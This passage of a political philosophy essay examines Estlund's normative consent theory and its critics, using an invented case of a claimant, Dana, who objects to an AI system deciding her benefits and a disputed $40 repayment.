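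Estlund finds a better connection in medical cases. A saxophonist might be in a coma with a disease that doctors can stop only by removing the fingers of his left hand. Without the operation, he would keep his career but lose the ability to sing. The doctors should ask which he would choose, given what he actually cares about. By contrast, John Rawls, whose social contract theory is about what principles people would choose under fair conditions, gives his imaginary choosers motives that come from the theory and that real people may not have. For this reason, Estlund's handbook chapter no longer treats as persuasive Rawls's claim that a just society comes close to being a voluntary scheme, which Estlund had used in 2011 to illustrate his own constraint.

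Normative consent could take people's actual concerns into account, as in Jen's case, where her other plans affect whether she must help Len. Estlund thinks this version arguably keeps some connection to the will, although he says he hasn't developed the argument. But he no longer thinks the theory needs such a connection. The theory still lets people refuse authority whenever refusing is permissible. He now calls its distinctive claim, that wrongful refusals are null, "anti-voluntarist", because it means that what a person wills sometimes has no moral effect.

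Enoch distinguishes two reasons why consent matters. One is nonalienation, which means that a person's life fits her deep commitments. A Christian Scientist who rejects blood transfusions for religious reasons has a stronger complaint about receiving one than a patient who would refuse only because he fears needles and wishes he didn't. If the Christian Scientist is unconscious, what she would have consented to still matters because it reflects her deep commitments.

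The other reason is sovereignty, or having the final say. Enoch imagines asking his daughter for the salt. She keeps it from him for the sake of his health, and he insists. It wouldn't help for her to say that he would have agreed with her under better conditions, because the decision is his. He thinks sovereignty is central to political authority, and concludes that hypothetical consent accounts of its legitimacy are "hopeless".

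That would be a serious problem if Estlund claimed that Dana keeps the final say because she should have agreed, but the anti-voluntarist version denies that she has the final say when refusing would be wrong. This avoids Enoch's criticism but gives up much of what made consent attractive. The agency couldn't tell Dana that she is following her own will when she obeys the AI system. If she is deeply committed to having people judge people, obeying might also alienate her from her own values.

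### Frank's dilemma

Nicolas Frank strengthens the direct authority objection in *Against Normative Consent*. Earlier critics suggested that there may be a more direct explanation whenever normative consent seems to explain a duty to obey. Frank argues that there must be one, because otherwise there is no duty to obey at all.

Frank begins with the point that consent usually involves a choice to accept or reject an arrangement, which a person can't have if she has a duty to accept it. He thinks a duty to consent must therefore leave her a different choice, about how to achieve something she has to achieve anyway. Suppose some neighbours have agreed that each will lend the others one garden tool a month. When a neighbour asks, the owner must consent to lend a tool, but she can decide which one. If she has already promised Judy the hedge trimmer for the hour after their meeting, Judy doesn't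 need her consent again when the meeting ends.

This leads to a dilemma. If the prior duty fixes exactly what a person must do, her consent is superfluous. For example, promising not to kill people for pleasure doesn't give her a duty not to, because she already has one. Consent to the state would be superfluous in the same way only if she already had a duty to obey the law, which is the duty normative consent was supposed to explain.

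If the prior duty is less specific, she can choose how to fulfil it, and need not do so by obeying. Someone with a duty to help others might join an aid society and then give money, help its members directly or work for it. Someone with a duty to support public security might contribute money or time without agreeing to obey every law. If for some reason only obedience would fulfil the duty, Frank thinks that reason already gives her a duty to obey, so her consent is again superfluous.

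Joe's case tests both parts of the dilemma. Frank compares Joe's promise to obey the attendant with a gambler's promise to pay a bet he has lost. The gambler's promise may reassure the winner, but he owed the money anyway. Likewise, if the passengers need the attendant to be in charge, Joe has to obey her even without a promise.

The bandages make this harder to defend. If Joe's prior duty were just to do what is best for the injured, he should get the water. To explain why he should get the bandages, Frank has to assume that Joe has a duty to follow the attendant even when she makes a small mistake. There could easily be such a duty, since people would die if everyone argued with her. But then Frank and Estlund agree about what Joe should do and differ only about why, so the example can't settle which of them is right. Frank's explanation is simpler because it doesn't rely on null refusals.

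Hall (2024) also prefers a simpler explanation in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*. He argues that Estlund's cases show a duty to complete an urgent task, which sometimes requires following a leader but not accepting the leader's authority. He adds that people would have reason to obey only orders relevant to the task. Estlund could accept this limit for the attendant, who can send Joe for bandages but not for the attendant's handbag. The limit is a bigger problem for a state, whose laws cover far more than one urgent task.

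Now suppose Joe's prior duty is only to help. He could carry people out of the wreck or follow a doctor on board, so he wouldn't have to accept the attendant's authority. But if the attendant is the only person who can organize the rescue, obeying her may be his only acceptable way to help. Frank would say that Joe then has a direct duty to obey.

Petra's case is a reason to doubt that this always follows. Her only acceptable option is to join the brigade, but she isn't under the chief's orders until she joins. A duty to accept an arrangement can therefore be completely specific without already including the duties that acceptance would create. Frank's dilemma seems to leave out this possibility.

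Frank also goes too far when he says that giving superfluous consent can't be a duty. A man who owes money might have to confirm the debt in writing so that the lender can plan. He would owe the money without the letter, but he should still write it. Frank allows that there could be other reasons to require consent, and his main point still holds, since the letter doesn't create the debt.

Estlund's reply that a ground can have a ground of its own doesn't answer this argument, because the reply assumes that the crash creates a duty to consent, which then creates a duty to obey. Frank reverses the last step by arguing that Joe should promise to obey because he already has to obey. If Frank is right, the duty to consent can't also explain the duty to obey, just as the letter can't explain the debt. Estlund's distinction between accepting new authority and already being under authority does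 address the argument. If the two differ, Joe could have to accept authority without already being under it. But the distinction alone doesn't show whether Joe is already under authority. Estlund's handbook chapter appeared after Frank's article and doesn't cite it.

So the direct authority objection puts the burden on Estlund to find a duty to obey that the facts alone can't explain equally well, and Joe's case doesn't clearly provide one. But the objection doesn't prove that normative consent explains nothing.

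### What the agency would need to show Dana

Frank traces his dilemma to a general difficulty he calls the Content Problem. A duty to obey has to leave enough open for the authority's decisions to matter, but also be specific enough to tie the person to that authority's decisions. Dana's duty to repay the $300 she actually owes leaves the AI system nothing to decide. A duty to support a fair benefits system leaves plenty open, but it doesn't require her to obey this AI system, and she might be able to fulfil it under some other arrangement. Neither duty explains why she would have to pay the other $40.

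If the direct authority objection succeeds, the agency must show that claimants have a direct duty to comply with the AI system's decisions, including some mistaken ones. It might argue again that it couldn't operate if claimants repaid only what they thought was right, so they should pay first and appeal afterwards. If that argument works, Dana must pay the $340 for now, and the claim that she should have consented to the system adds nothing. If it fails, her wrongful refusal to consent can't give her a duty to pay.

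This would also change what Dana has to argue. She could have a reasonable objection to the AI system and still have a direct duty to pay, as people sometimes must pay a tax they reasonably oppose. Or she could have refused only because she dislikes the agency's director. That might be wrong, but she could still not owe the extra $40. The agency would have to defend its rule of paying first and explain why it should apply when no official has looked at the figures.

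## Which wrongful refusals still count

Even if the duty to consent explains something, Estlund also needs step 4 of his argument, that wrongful refusals of authority are null. People generally have to respect a refusal even when it is made for bad reasons, so Estlund has to explain why refusing authority is different. How much the agency could gain from this difference depends on what it wants to do to Dana.

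### Sex, a car and a stranded dog

The clearest example of a wrongful refusal that still counts is a refusal of sex. Estlund imagines a couple who promised, when they married, to be sexually available to each other to some degree. A partner who refused every time might be breaking that promise, but the other partner still may not go ahead without actual consent. Readers who doubt that anyone can have a duty to agree to sex can instead imagine someone who agrees and then withdraws consent just to anger their partner. That might be cruel, but the partner still has to stop.

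Wrongful refusals about property often still count too. Suppose a man asks to borrow a friend's car to get to the cinema. She doesn't need it that evening, and she has recently borrowed his several times. It would be wrong for her to refuse, but if she does, he isn't permitted to take the car. In another of Estlund's cases, a dog has settled in a neighbour's yard and its owner asks to come in and get it. The neighbour could reasonably keep out a dangerous criminal, but he refuses the owner only to frustrate her. If the dog is safe and will soon leave by itself, she may still have to stay out.

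In an emergency, however, perhaps wrongful refusals about property are sometimes null. If the dog will die without immediate help, most people would probably say that its owner may climb the fence. In *Against Normative Consent*, Frank suggests that a car owner may have to lend the car to someone who needs quick medical attention. If the owner refused and the patient's family took the car, few people would blame the family.

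But the refusal might still count and just matter less than a life. Suppose the dog's owner has to break the fence to get in. If the neighbour's refusal were null, it would be as if he had agreed to let her break it, and she might owe him nothing. More likely, she should apologize and pay for the repair. That would make sense if the emergency outweighed his refusal without cancelling it.

One of Frank's examples supports this explanation. A starving person takes some food from someone who has plenty. The owner is furious but doesn't interfere, because he knows he has a duty to help the hungry. Frank doesn't think the owner has consented. We don't need to imagine that he did, because the other person's hunger is enough to explain why taking the food was permissible.

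Governments often act in emergencies, so they could easily confuse a power justified by the emergency with one justified by a wrongful refusal. If police may carry a man out of his house as floodwater rises, the flood justifies it, whether or not he should have agreed to go. That justification ends when the water goes down.

### The roommate's stereo

Estlund thinks some wrongful refusals are null even when authority isn't at issue. He imagines two roommates, one of whom never lets the other listen to the stereo. Normally the one who wants music should ask, and the other may say no. But the other has a duty not to say no every time, and after a certain point his refusals stop having any effect. If his roommate were asking for sex, his refusals would never lose their effect. Estlund concludes that being wrong isn't enough to make a refusal null, and that it also matters what is being refused.

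Edmundson preferred to say that the roommate has forfeited his right to object. Estlund replied that this seems to be another way of saying that the roommate's objections are null. But the roommate loses his veto by abusing it repeatedly, whereas Joe has abused nothing before he turns the flight attendant down, and Dana may never have refused the agency anything before. So the stereo case shows at most that people can lose a power to refuse through repeated misuse. It gives less support to the claim that a single wrongful refusal has no effect.

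The stereo case also differs from the car case because the car's owner is protecting something of her own, while the difficult roommate is restricting what someone else does with his free time. An agency that is only buying software and testing it on invented files is like the roommate who wants music, since it owns its computers and Dana objects to how it uses them. The comparison fails once the system reads Dana's bank records or cuts off her money.

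### Duties without permissions

Estlund admits he doesn't know what separates the null refusals from the others. But he notices that if refusals of sex and the car were null, someone could interfere with another person's body or property. When a refusal of authority is null, the person who refused gains a duty to obey, but nobody gains permission to do anything to her. Even the permission to issue commands would have to come from somewhere else.

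Suppose the flight attendant needs Joe's jacket to keep an injured passenger warm. If she orders him to hand it over, he may have a duty to obey, even though he refused to accept her authority. But normative consent wouldn't permit her to pull the jacket off him. If she may do that, it is because the passenger is freezing.

This limit is Estlund's answer to an objection from Edmundson. Edmundson's *Consent & Its Cousins* (2011) argues that consent has special powers in everyday life, but that consent theories can't claim enough of them to justify political obligation. In one of his cases, which Estlund quotes in his reply, a wealthy person has just received a $5 bill in change, and a destitute person they walk past asks for it to buy desperately needed food. The wealthy person refuses, which is very wrong.

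Edmundson allows that if things were bad enough, the destitute person might be justified in taking the money by force. But he argues that if wrongful refusals can be null, people should have at least some justification for treating the wealthy person as having already given the money away, which he finds hard to accept.

Estlund also finds this hard to accept, but he denies that it follows from his theory. It would follow from a different theory he calls normative transfer, which treats any transfer that should have happened as having happened. The money would then belong to the destitute person, who could stop the wealthy person from taking it back and perhaps even pull it out of his hand. Normative consent permits none of this, because it only creates a duty to obey.

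According to Estlund, Sreenivasan had raised a similar objection in 2009, and Richardson thought the distinction between permitting actions and creating authority could answer it. The distinction does answer it in one sense, since it lets Estlund reject normative transfer without contradicting himself. But it protects people less than it may seem to, because a duty to hand something over can be as bad for a person as a permission for someone else to take it.

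Suppose the destitute person asks the wealthy one to agree to follow instructions about his spare change, then orders him to hand over $6 when $5 would have paid for the meal. If refusing to agree would have been wrong, Estlund's theory could imply that the wealthy person owes the sixth dollar too, which is about as hard to believe as normative transfer. Estlund's best reply is probably that the wealthy person had a duty to give the money but not to accept anyone's authority over it, so refusing that authority wasn't wrong. The agency should expect the same reply from Dana. She may have to repay what she owes without having to accept the AI system's authority to determine how much that is.

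### Heavy taxes and light touches

Estlund later suggested that commands and impositions differ because people have a stronger interest in not being open to interference than in staying free of duties. A wrongful refusal could then still rule out interference but not authority.

He also saw a problem with this. His theory has to treat a wrongful refusal as null when it concerns a tax law but effective when it concerns a gentle touch, even though the tax law can take a large part of people's income and the touch takes almost nothing from them. Property raises the same difficulty, because letting someone fetch a dog from the yard is a far smaller burden than a year's taxes. He called this an important unanswered question and said it needed more work before anyone should accept the theory.

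He doesn't need a perfectly sharp line. A wrongful refusal might fail to block some very small impositions but still block some very demanding commands. This leaves Dana some room to refuse even where the agency only gives orders. An order to repay $340 over a year is fairly mild, but an order to sell her home is a good candidate for a command that even a wrongful refusal would block.

One could defend the line by noting that Estlund sets enforcement aside when he discusses taxes. The duty alone doesn't take the money, which stays with the taxpayer until she sends it. This makes a difference to someone who is willing to ignore her duties. But a conscientious taxpayer will send the money and end up just as poor as if the state had taken it.

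Work on the value of consent suggests a better defence. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) argues that people need to be able to let others touch them, enter their homes and take their money without being wronged. Otherwise they could hardly have surgery, get a neighbour to water their plants or buy a pizza. Renzo thinks they also have an interest in controlling whether others wrong them, even when that control won't change what happens.

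For example, a father sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't reach him in time. Renzo argues that the father can still determine whether his son is stealing, because it isn't theft if the father decides to let him have the money, although the money disappears either way. If this kind of control is valuable, an unwanted touch can be serious even when it is light, because someone else has decided that it was allowed. Estlund would then not have to show that a touch is more burdensome than a tax.

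However, people also seem to have an interest in controlling their duties. Promises and contracts are valuable partly because they let people choose what they will owe. Anyone who offers this defence needs to explain why the wrongness of a refusal overrides this interest but not the interest in controlling permissions.

Renzo points out that consent also matters to the people who receive it, because they need to know what they may do without wronging anyone. If wrongful refusals of touch didn't count, people would have to judge whether someone's reasons for saying no were good enough, and anyone who judged badly would commit an assault. People are much safer if a refusal counts whatever the reasons for it.

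Mistakes about authority needn't be so harmful. If an official wrongly concludes that Dana's refusal was null and sends her a repayment order, nobody has touched her or her money, and she can decline to pay. This is a reason to be stricter about impositions than about commands, but it applies only to orders that nobody enforces. If the agency will collect the money whatever she does, she will lose it because of the agency's mistake.

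### Taking organs from people who never said yes

Organ donation shows what can happen when someone uses normative consent to justify an imposition. When Manson discussed the issue in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent* (2013), British law prohibited doctors from taking organs after death without appropriate consent. Only 25% of people had registered as donors, although far more said they were willing, and about 1,000 people a year died waiting for a transplant. Under an opt-out system, doctors may use the organs of anyone who hasn't objected. Defenders of such systems usually presume that people who stay silent consent, but some of those people would have said no if asked.

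Saunders (2010), in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, used Estlund's idea to argue that doctors don't need to guess what silent people wanted. If it is wrong for someone to withhold consent, her lack of consent may have no moral force. Most people could save lives after their death with little sacrifice, so most of them ought to consent.

Saunders goes beyond what Estlund claims for normative consent. He wants to show that doctors may remove organs from the dead, not that people have to obey a command.

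Saunders also lets people opt out of organ donation, even for bad reasons. In passages that Manson quotes, Saunders compares people who opt out without a good excuse to someone who won't save a drowning child because it would mean getting wet. He still thinks doctors should not take these people's organs, just as people must respect a partner's refusal of sex. So on his view, a wrongful refusal still prevents doctors from taking organs, but silence doesn't. Estlund treated refusal and silence alike in his two cases about Jodi.

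Manson argues that Saunders's proposal is unstable. If doctors need consent to take organs, it isn't enough that people are wrong to withhold it. An owner may be wrong to stop a poor person from taking possessions the owner hardly uses, but that doesn't make taking them permissible. Saunders could make the duty to consent stronger, so that people have no right to withhold consent. But then asking for consent would be pointless, and it would be hard to explain why people may opt out, since they would have a duty to consent unless they refused.

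Manson thinks the proposal makes more sense if Saunders gives up the idea that doctors need consent. Doctors would then be free to use a person's organs unless she had objected. Manson finds this coherent and sees something important in the moral case for it. But consent would hardly matter, except when someone who had objected changed her mind, which is why he says that normative consent isn't consent.

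Manson makes the same complaint about Estlund. Threats and lies make consent null by interfering with a person's will, but when consent is "null" for moral reasons, he argues, it is irrelevant. He mentions a French case in which a man with dwarfism agreed to let others throw him for entertainment, and the courts banned the practice to protect human dignity. Manson says the man's consent wasn't defective. On the courts' view, he had a right he couldn't waive. Joe, likewise, would have a duty to obey from the start and would be mistaken to think it depended on his agreement.

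Against Estlund, this objection is close to the direct authority objection, and he could answer it in the same way. It is stronger against Saunders because, if doctors may already use organs without consent, the claim that people ought to have consented adds nothing to the doctors' permission.

Saunders's model would not let an agency override the refusal of Dana, who has objected, because Saunders thinks an explicit refusal stands even if the reasons for it are bad. Under the model, the agency could announce that its AI system will use everyone's records unless they object, but this could at most help with claimants who knew they could object and didn't. Even there, Manson's criticism applies. The agency would have to show that it may use the records without consent, and then it would no longer need to argue about whether claimants should have agreed.

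### Which AI decisions a null refusal could affect

Estlund's distinction between commands and impositions can be used to sort public decisions by AI systems, though he doesn't do this himself. The table assumes that the dissenter was wrong to refuse and that the rest of Estlund's theory is true.

| AI decision | Command or imposition | What normative consent could add | What would need another justification |
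|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering Dana to repay money | Command | A duty to pay | Taking the money from her account |
| Ordering residents to leave before a flood | Command | A duty to leave | Carrying them out |
| Stopping a benefit | Imposition, if the agency owes the money | Nothing | Keeping the money from her |
| Detaining someone | Imposition | Nothing | Locking the person up |
| Watching someone's home or movements | Imposition | Nothing | The surveillance |
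| Using someone's personal data | Imposition | Nothing | Collecting and analysing the data |

An agency can often get the same result by ordering a person to do something or by acting without their cooperation. It could order Dana to send in her bank statements, or get them directly from the bank. A court's AI system could order a defendant to report to a police station at noon, or direct officers to arrest him. Normative consent might help justify the order in each case, but it can't justify the other option just because the person disobeyed.

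So the agency could use normative consent to argue that Dana must pay the whole $340 for now. If she didn't pay, it couldn't use the same argument to justify deducting the extra $40 from her next benefit payment, because a deduction is an imposition. The agency would need a separate justification for collecting money she doesn't owe, and even for sending her the order.

The repayment order itself may depend on an imposition, because the AI system has to read Dana's records before it can work out what she owes. The agency may have permission to use them, perhaps from a statute or because she agreed to this use when she applied. But the fact that she should have accepted the system doesn't give the agency that permission. If it has no permission at all, it is asking her to accept an authority that can operate only by wronging her, and it is hard to see why she would have a duty to agree to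 that. The agency therefore has to justify its use of her data before it can say that refusing was wrong.

### Whether stopping a benefit takes something from Dana

Taking effect whether or not someone cooperates can't be enough to make something an imposition, though Dana's stopped payments have so far counted as impositions for that reason. If a man stops giving a colleague free lifts to work, he doesn't need her cooperation, but he hasn't interfered with her or her property, because he was only doing her a favour. It would be different if she had paid him for the month.

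Suppose Dana's income has risen above the legal limit and the AI system correctly ends her benefit. The agency no longer owes her the money, so, like the colleague, it doesn't need her permission. Her refusal to accept the system doesn't entitle her to further payments, whether or not refusing was wrong.

Now suppose the system misread a payslip and Dana still qualifies. By keeping the money, the agency breaches a duty to pay her, even if this isn't interference with her property because the money never reached her account. Renzo describes consent as a way of releasing others from duties they owe us, and the agency would need Dana to release it from this one. Normative consent can't do that, because it only gives her a duty to obey.

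The agency could try to turn the stopped payment into a command by ordering Dana to give up her claim. Even if she had a duty to obey, she would still have the claim until she gave it up. Treating the claim as already given up would be normative transfer, which Estlund rejects.

Some benefits are harder to classify because the law sets no fixed amount. A hardship fund might let the agency award whatever it thinks reasonable. Dana has no right to a particular sum, but she may have a right to proper consideration of her application. Whether a person must consider it depends on the fund's rules and on any legal right she has to refuse an automated decision. If she has a right to a human decision, the agency can't deny her one by arguing that she should have accepted the AI system. If she has no such right, the agency can use the system without her agreement, but it must still consider her application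 properly.

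## When accepting AI decisions could be a duty

So far we have assumed that Dana was wrong to refuse the AI system, but the agency still has to explain why. It isn't enough to show that the system would do the job better, since people often turn down better options without doing anything wrong. For example, a town might vote to keep its slow bus route because the residents like the view.

Estlund offers three reasons why refusing an authority might be wrong. An urgent task may depend on people accepting the authority, fairness may require them to carry part of a shared burden, or others may need to know that they are committed to obeying. An agency could try to use any of these reasons to defend an AI system.

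### Urgent tasks and fair shares

Some philosophers think urgent tasks create authority directly, so that people must obey anyone who is well placed to complete a sufficiently important task with their cooperation. Estlund objects that importance isn't enough. If one religion is true, a temple to its god might be extremely valuable, but the believers wouldn't have the authority to order a passing stranger to carry bricks. Someone organizing a rescue at sea would have the authority to give a stranger orders. Estlund explains the difference by saying that it would be wrong to refuse the rescuer's authority, but not the temple builders'.

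That seems right about both cases, but it doesn't explain why refusing is wrong in only one of them. Part of the answer must be that a person will die without the rescue, which people of any religion can recognize as a terrible loss. A benefits backlog is more like the rescue than the temple. A claimant with no other income can lose her home in eight months, and a backdated payment won't restore it. If a million people wait eight months each, their waits total more than 660,000 years. Dana's agency could cut that to less than 3,000 years by using the AI system.

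The agency would have to be careful with these totals. Some of the million cases are routine reviews of people who go on receiving money while they wait. Most of the 50,000 wrong decisions avoided might be small overpayments. Suppose the officials wrongly turn away 30,000 people in need each year and the AI system would turn away 35,000. Total mistakes would fall by half, but more people would go hungry.

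Even a very urgent task doesn't require people to do everything they can. Estlund compares the duty to accept political authority with the duty to help relieve world poverty. He thinks the duty to relieve poverty requires only a fair share, which is a contribution that would solve or greatly reduce the problem if everyone made a similar one.

Although people in need live everywhere, Dana could still owe something to this agency in particular. Estlund argues that the best way to meet a worldwide need is often to divide the work into districts. If a charity opened offices around the world and each told local residents what to contribute, people should probably follow their own office's instructions. He adds that the office would have to be reasonably effective and either the only one or the obvious one to work with. An AI system isn't the only option while officials are still available to make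 the decisions.

Fairness may give the agency a better argument, because it doesn't depend on there being an emergency. According to fair contribution theory, people shouldn't take advantage of others' cooperation without doing their part. The philosopher Robert Nozick and others criticized this theory with examples of people who don't seem to owe anything for benefits they can't avoid or never sought.

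Estlund uses the theory differently, imagining a state that collects taxes for national defence and tries to divide the cost fairly, but sometimes charges a person too much. A duty to pay a fair share wouldn't cover the excess. But if the state had asked her beforehand to accept its authority, the prospect of some mistakes might not have been a good enough reason to refuse. Her duty to pay the mistaken bill would then come from the authority she should have accepted.

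This is close to the agency's claim about the extra $40. Other claimants put up with occasional overcharges, and their payments keep the fund going. If Dana pays only what she thinks is right, she gets the same protection on better terms than they do.

Weck (2011), in *Two Moral Task Accounts of Democratic Authority*, gives a reason to doubt that fairness requires obedience. Fairness requires people to be subject to similar terms, but those terms could be less demanding than obedience. If everyone treated the law as a weighty reason rather than a binding order, and the state enforced it equally against all of them, nobody would be taking advantage of anybody else.

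Dana could propose terms like that for the agency, under which every claimant would pay the undisputed part of an order immediately and the disputed part only after losing an appeal. She would pay the $300 now and wait for a decision about the $40. The agency might have good practical objections, but it couldn't complain that Dana was asking for special treatment.

### The compliance gap

Estlund's own argument about the state relies more on the assurance people give each other by promising to obey the law. A promise can be worth having even when it changes little. For example, a host may want a friend to promise to come on Sunday even though the friend nearly always comes anyway. Similarly, doctors may have a duty to take an oath even though taking it doesn't itself cure patients.

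Richardson objected that people in an established society may already have enough assurance. They can see that most others obey, and they may have built up "social capital" that makes further promises unnecessary. If so, nobody has a duty to provide more assurance by promising.

Estlund replies that established societies still have what he calls a compliance gap. This is the difference between how much people comply for other reasons and how much they would comply if they generally believed the law had authority over them. If the gap does enough harm, each person has a duty to help close it by promising to obey.

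Estlund uses tax evasion to suggest how large the gap could be. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that domestic evasion cost $353 billion in 2001. Investigators also alleged that the Swiss bank UBS had hidden $18 billion of assets, though the lost tax would be only part of that sum. Estlund guesses that many evaders think they are doing nothing wrong, which they could hardly think if they had promised to obey. He also counts people who obey because they believe in the law's authority, since they might stop if they lost that belief.

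Tax evasion is large, but the figures don't show how much of it a promise would prevent. Someone who evades tax knowing it is wrong might break a promise just as easily. Estlund also points out that evaders benefit from the money they keep, and that tax rates are presumably higher because governments expect some evasion. He presents his conclusion as a conjecture. It may be correct, but Richardson could reasonably ask for evidence that commitments change people's behavior before accepting that everyone has a duty to make one.

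An AI system could itself create a compliance gap. Suppose Dana's agency sends out 200,000 repayment orders a year, averaging $300 each. Claimants paid 90% of the total when officials made the decisions, but they pay only 80% now that an AI system makes them, because some feel no duty to obey a computer. The agency loses $6 million a year that it would have spent on hardship grants. If claimants would go back to paying 90% once they had committed themselves to obeying, the agency would have the kind of reason Estlund describes to ask for that commitment.

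But Richardson's objection is stronger here than it is against a whole legal system. The agency might recover most of the $6 million by explaining its calculations or having an official confirm each order, and then nobody would need to promise anything. The agency also caused this gap itself by replacing the officials, so it can't hold Dana responsible for removing the distrust it created, at least not before trying to earn her trust.

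### What AI has improved so far

A duty to accept an AI system would depend on the system's actual benefits. The figures for Dana's agency are invented, and the evidence from real governments is more limited.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that AI matching improved refugees' employment in Switzerland. Placement officers entered refugees' cases into a tool that randomly assigned each case to one of two groups. By mid-June 2023, the trial had randomized 2,050 eligible cases, covering 2,209 adults, with 1,025 cases in each group. Because the assignment was random, the result is much stronger evidence than a comparison of refugees before and after a government adopts new software.

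However, it doesn't show that AI would decide Dana's case well. A placement can improve someone's chances of finding a job without being the one correct placement. A benefits decision has to follow rules about income and household size, and a claimant who qualifies has a right to the money even if paying it wouldn't lead to any measurable improvement.

Research on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, is closer to Dana's situation. A 2025 federal law will make states pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. States could start paying in October 2027, and some could owe more than a billion dollars a year.

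Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared ways for states to find mistakes before they send out money. A statistical model can score cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but a reviewer still has to find the error. A language model could read the file and flag a specific problem, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In simulations using federal audit records, reviewing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags.

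The assumptions could explain a difference of this size. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag, that 80% of flags point to real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of those. That comes to about eight minutes for each corrected error. Without flags, checking one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any error there. If a third of the parts checked contained errors, reviewers would need an hour for each correction.

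Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI's flags in this study by taking errors that auditors had already recorded, leaving some out at random, and adding false ones. No AI system read any files. The cost advantage held across a wide range of assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood describes AI's ability to find these errors as "largely unproven". The simulated system also only advises, and an official corrects the case.

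Results with real caseworkers are less dramatic. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which treats access to SNAP as a queueing problem, describes a randomized trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions. Working out how people and AI should share the task remained crucial. The queueing model can also be used to calculate the effects of AI that shortens service times, but it doesn't show that AI actually shortens them.

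None of this work tested a system that decides benefit claims by itself. Before an agency could say Dana had a duty to accept such a system, it would need to run the system on real cases and compare it with the officials on the mistakes and delays that hurt people most.

### Whether Dana's acceptance adds anything

The flight attendant needs Joe's help, because nobody will fetch the bandages if he refuses. By contrast, an AI system can read Dana's file, calculate her benefit and pay her even if she objects to every step.

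The Swiss trial is an extreme example because it was double-blind. Neither the refugees nor the people who dealt with them knew which group each refugee was in. Accepting AI matching wasn't what helped the refugees find work, because they didn't know whether AI had any role in their placement.

Weck argues that this problem affects ordinary states too. David Hume thought people must obey the government because society couldn't survive otherwise. But societies survive a lot of lawbreaking, and the success of a large project almost never depends on one person. Weck calls overlooking this "Hume's Mistake", and thinks Estlund avoids it by asking what each person's fair share is, not whether the project would fail without her. By that test, Dana can't excuse herself by saying that one refusal in a million makes no difference.

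This answer works only if everyone's acceptance together would achieve something. If all taxpayers stopped paying, there would be no national defence. But the AI system could still make 950,000 correct decisions a year and pay people within a day even if all million claimants privately rejected its authority. The agency therefore has a bigger problem than the small size of Dana's contribution, because a million such contributions might also achieve very little.

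Acceptance would add more where the agency needs people to act. Claimants who thought they had to obey repayment orders would probably pay sooner, and the agency would spend less on reminders and debt collectors. These claimants might also follow instructions to come to an interview or report a new job. Such orders and instructions are commands, which normative consent could cover.

Claimants could also contribute information. The AI system that Chohlas-Wood imagines could compare a payslip with the wage a caseworker typed in, but it couldn't detect income from a job that nobody had mentioned. An AI system that decided cases would have the same weakness. Claimants who accepted it might take more care to report what it couldn't detect. But they already have a duty to be honest about their income, whoever decides their cases, so the agency would need to show that accepting the AI system's authority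 adds something to that duty.

The agency's clearest complaint is about the burden of running parallel procedures. Suppose it lets objectors have an official decide their cases, and has enough staff to decide 50,000 cases a year. If 80,000 people ask for an official each year, the backlog grows by 30,000 cases a year. Some of those people may have urgent reasons for needing a person, and an objector who only dislikes computers makes them wait longer, so it could be wrong for her to insist.

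Even so, Dana's refusal takes up officials' time only if the agency respects it and doesn't let the AI system decide her case anyway. She could also take on much of the burden of her objection herself by offering to wait until the officials have dealt with everyone who needs them more, although the agency would still have to employ someone to hear her case.

The best reasons for using the system are that it would pay people sooner and wrongly refuse fewer of them, but these benefits come mostly from decisions that require nothing from claimants. The agency needs authority mainly for repayment orders and other instructions, where the benefits are smaller. So it can't use the system's whole value to show that people must obey those few orders. This adds to the difficulty Frank's dilemma raised about how specific the prior duty has to be.

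### Other ways to reach the same result

Dana's refusal makes other people worse off only by as much as the AI system improves on the best alternative. The agency has so far compared the system with the officials as they work now, which makes the system look better than a comparison with the best alternative would.

If most of the eight months is time in a queue, about 667,000 cases are waiting at any moment. The officials may already be deciding cases as fast as new ones arrive, with the wait caused by an old backlog. If so, a third more staff could decide an extra 333,000 cases a year and clear the backlog in two years. The original staff could then keep the queue short, as long as applications didn't rise. But new officials need training, and two years is a long time for people who need money now.

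Better checks could reduce mistakes even if more staff wouldn't. Chohlas-Wood reports that one state expected to reduce its overall payment error rate by about 25% by using three simple rules to choose which cases to check. Experienced staff needed less than five minutes a case to check income. The payment error rate measures money, not the number of wrong decisions, but a similar percentage reduction in mistakes at Dana's agency would lower them from 100,000 to 75,000 a year.

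AI advice might do even better. Suppose three-quarters of the officials' mistakes are visible in the files, with one mistake per wrong decision. If AI flags worked as well as Chohlas-Wood assumes, reviewers would correct 48,000 mistakes and leave 52,000. They would check 75,000 flags in about 6,250 hours, roughly a year's work for four people. Caseworkers would also need time to correct the cases returned to them.

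The agency could also ask the legislature for simpler rules. A fixed housing allowance, for example, would leave less to check and get wrong, because no one would have to work out each household's rent and heating costs. But some households would receive less than they need and others more, so fewer errors wouldn't always mean fairer payments.

The table applies these estimates to Dana's agency.

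| Option | Waiting time | Wrong decisions a year | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials as they work now | 8 months | 100,000 | Current staff |
| A third more staff for two years | Much shorter after two years | About 100,000 | Temporary wages and training |
| Officials with simple targeted checks | About 8 months | About 75,000 | A few minutes per case checked |
| Officials with AI flags | About 8 months | About 52,000 | The software and about four reviewers |
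| Simpler rules | Shorter | Fewer, by an unknown amount | Less precise payments |
| AI delegation | 1 day | 50,000 | The software, appeals and any parallel procedure |

The agency could combine temporary staff with AI flags. After two years it would have a short queue and about 52,000 wrong decisions, only 2,000 more than under AI delegation. The flags might work less well in practice, but an agency that trusts AI to decide a million cases has little reason to doubt that AI can point out 75,000 possible mistakes.

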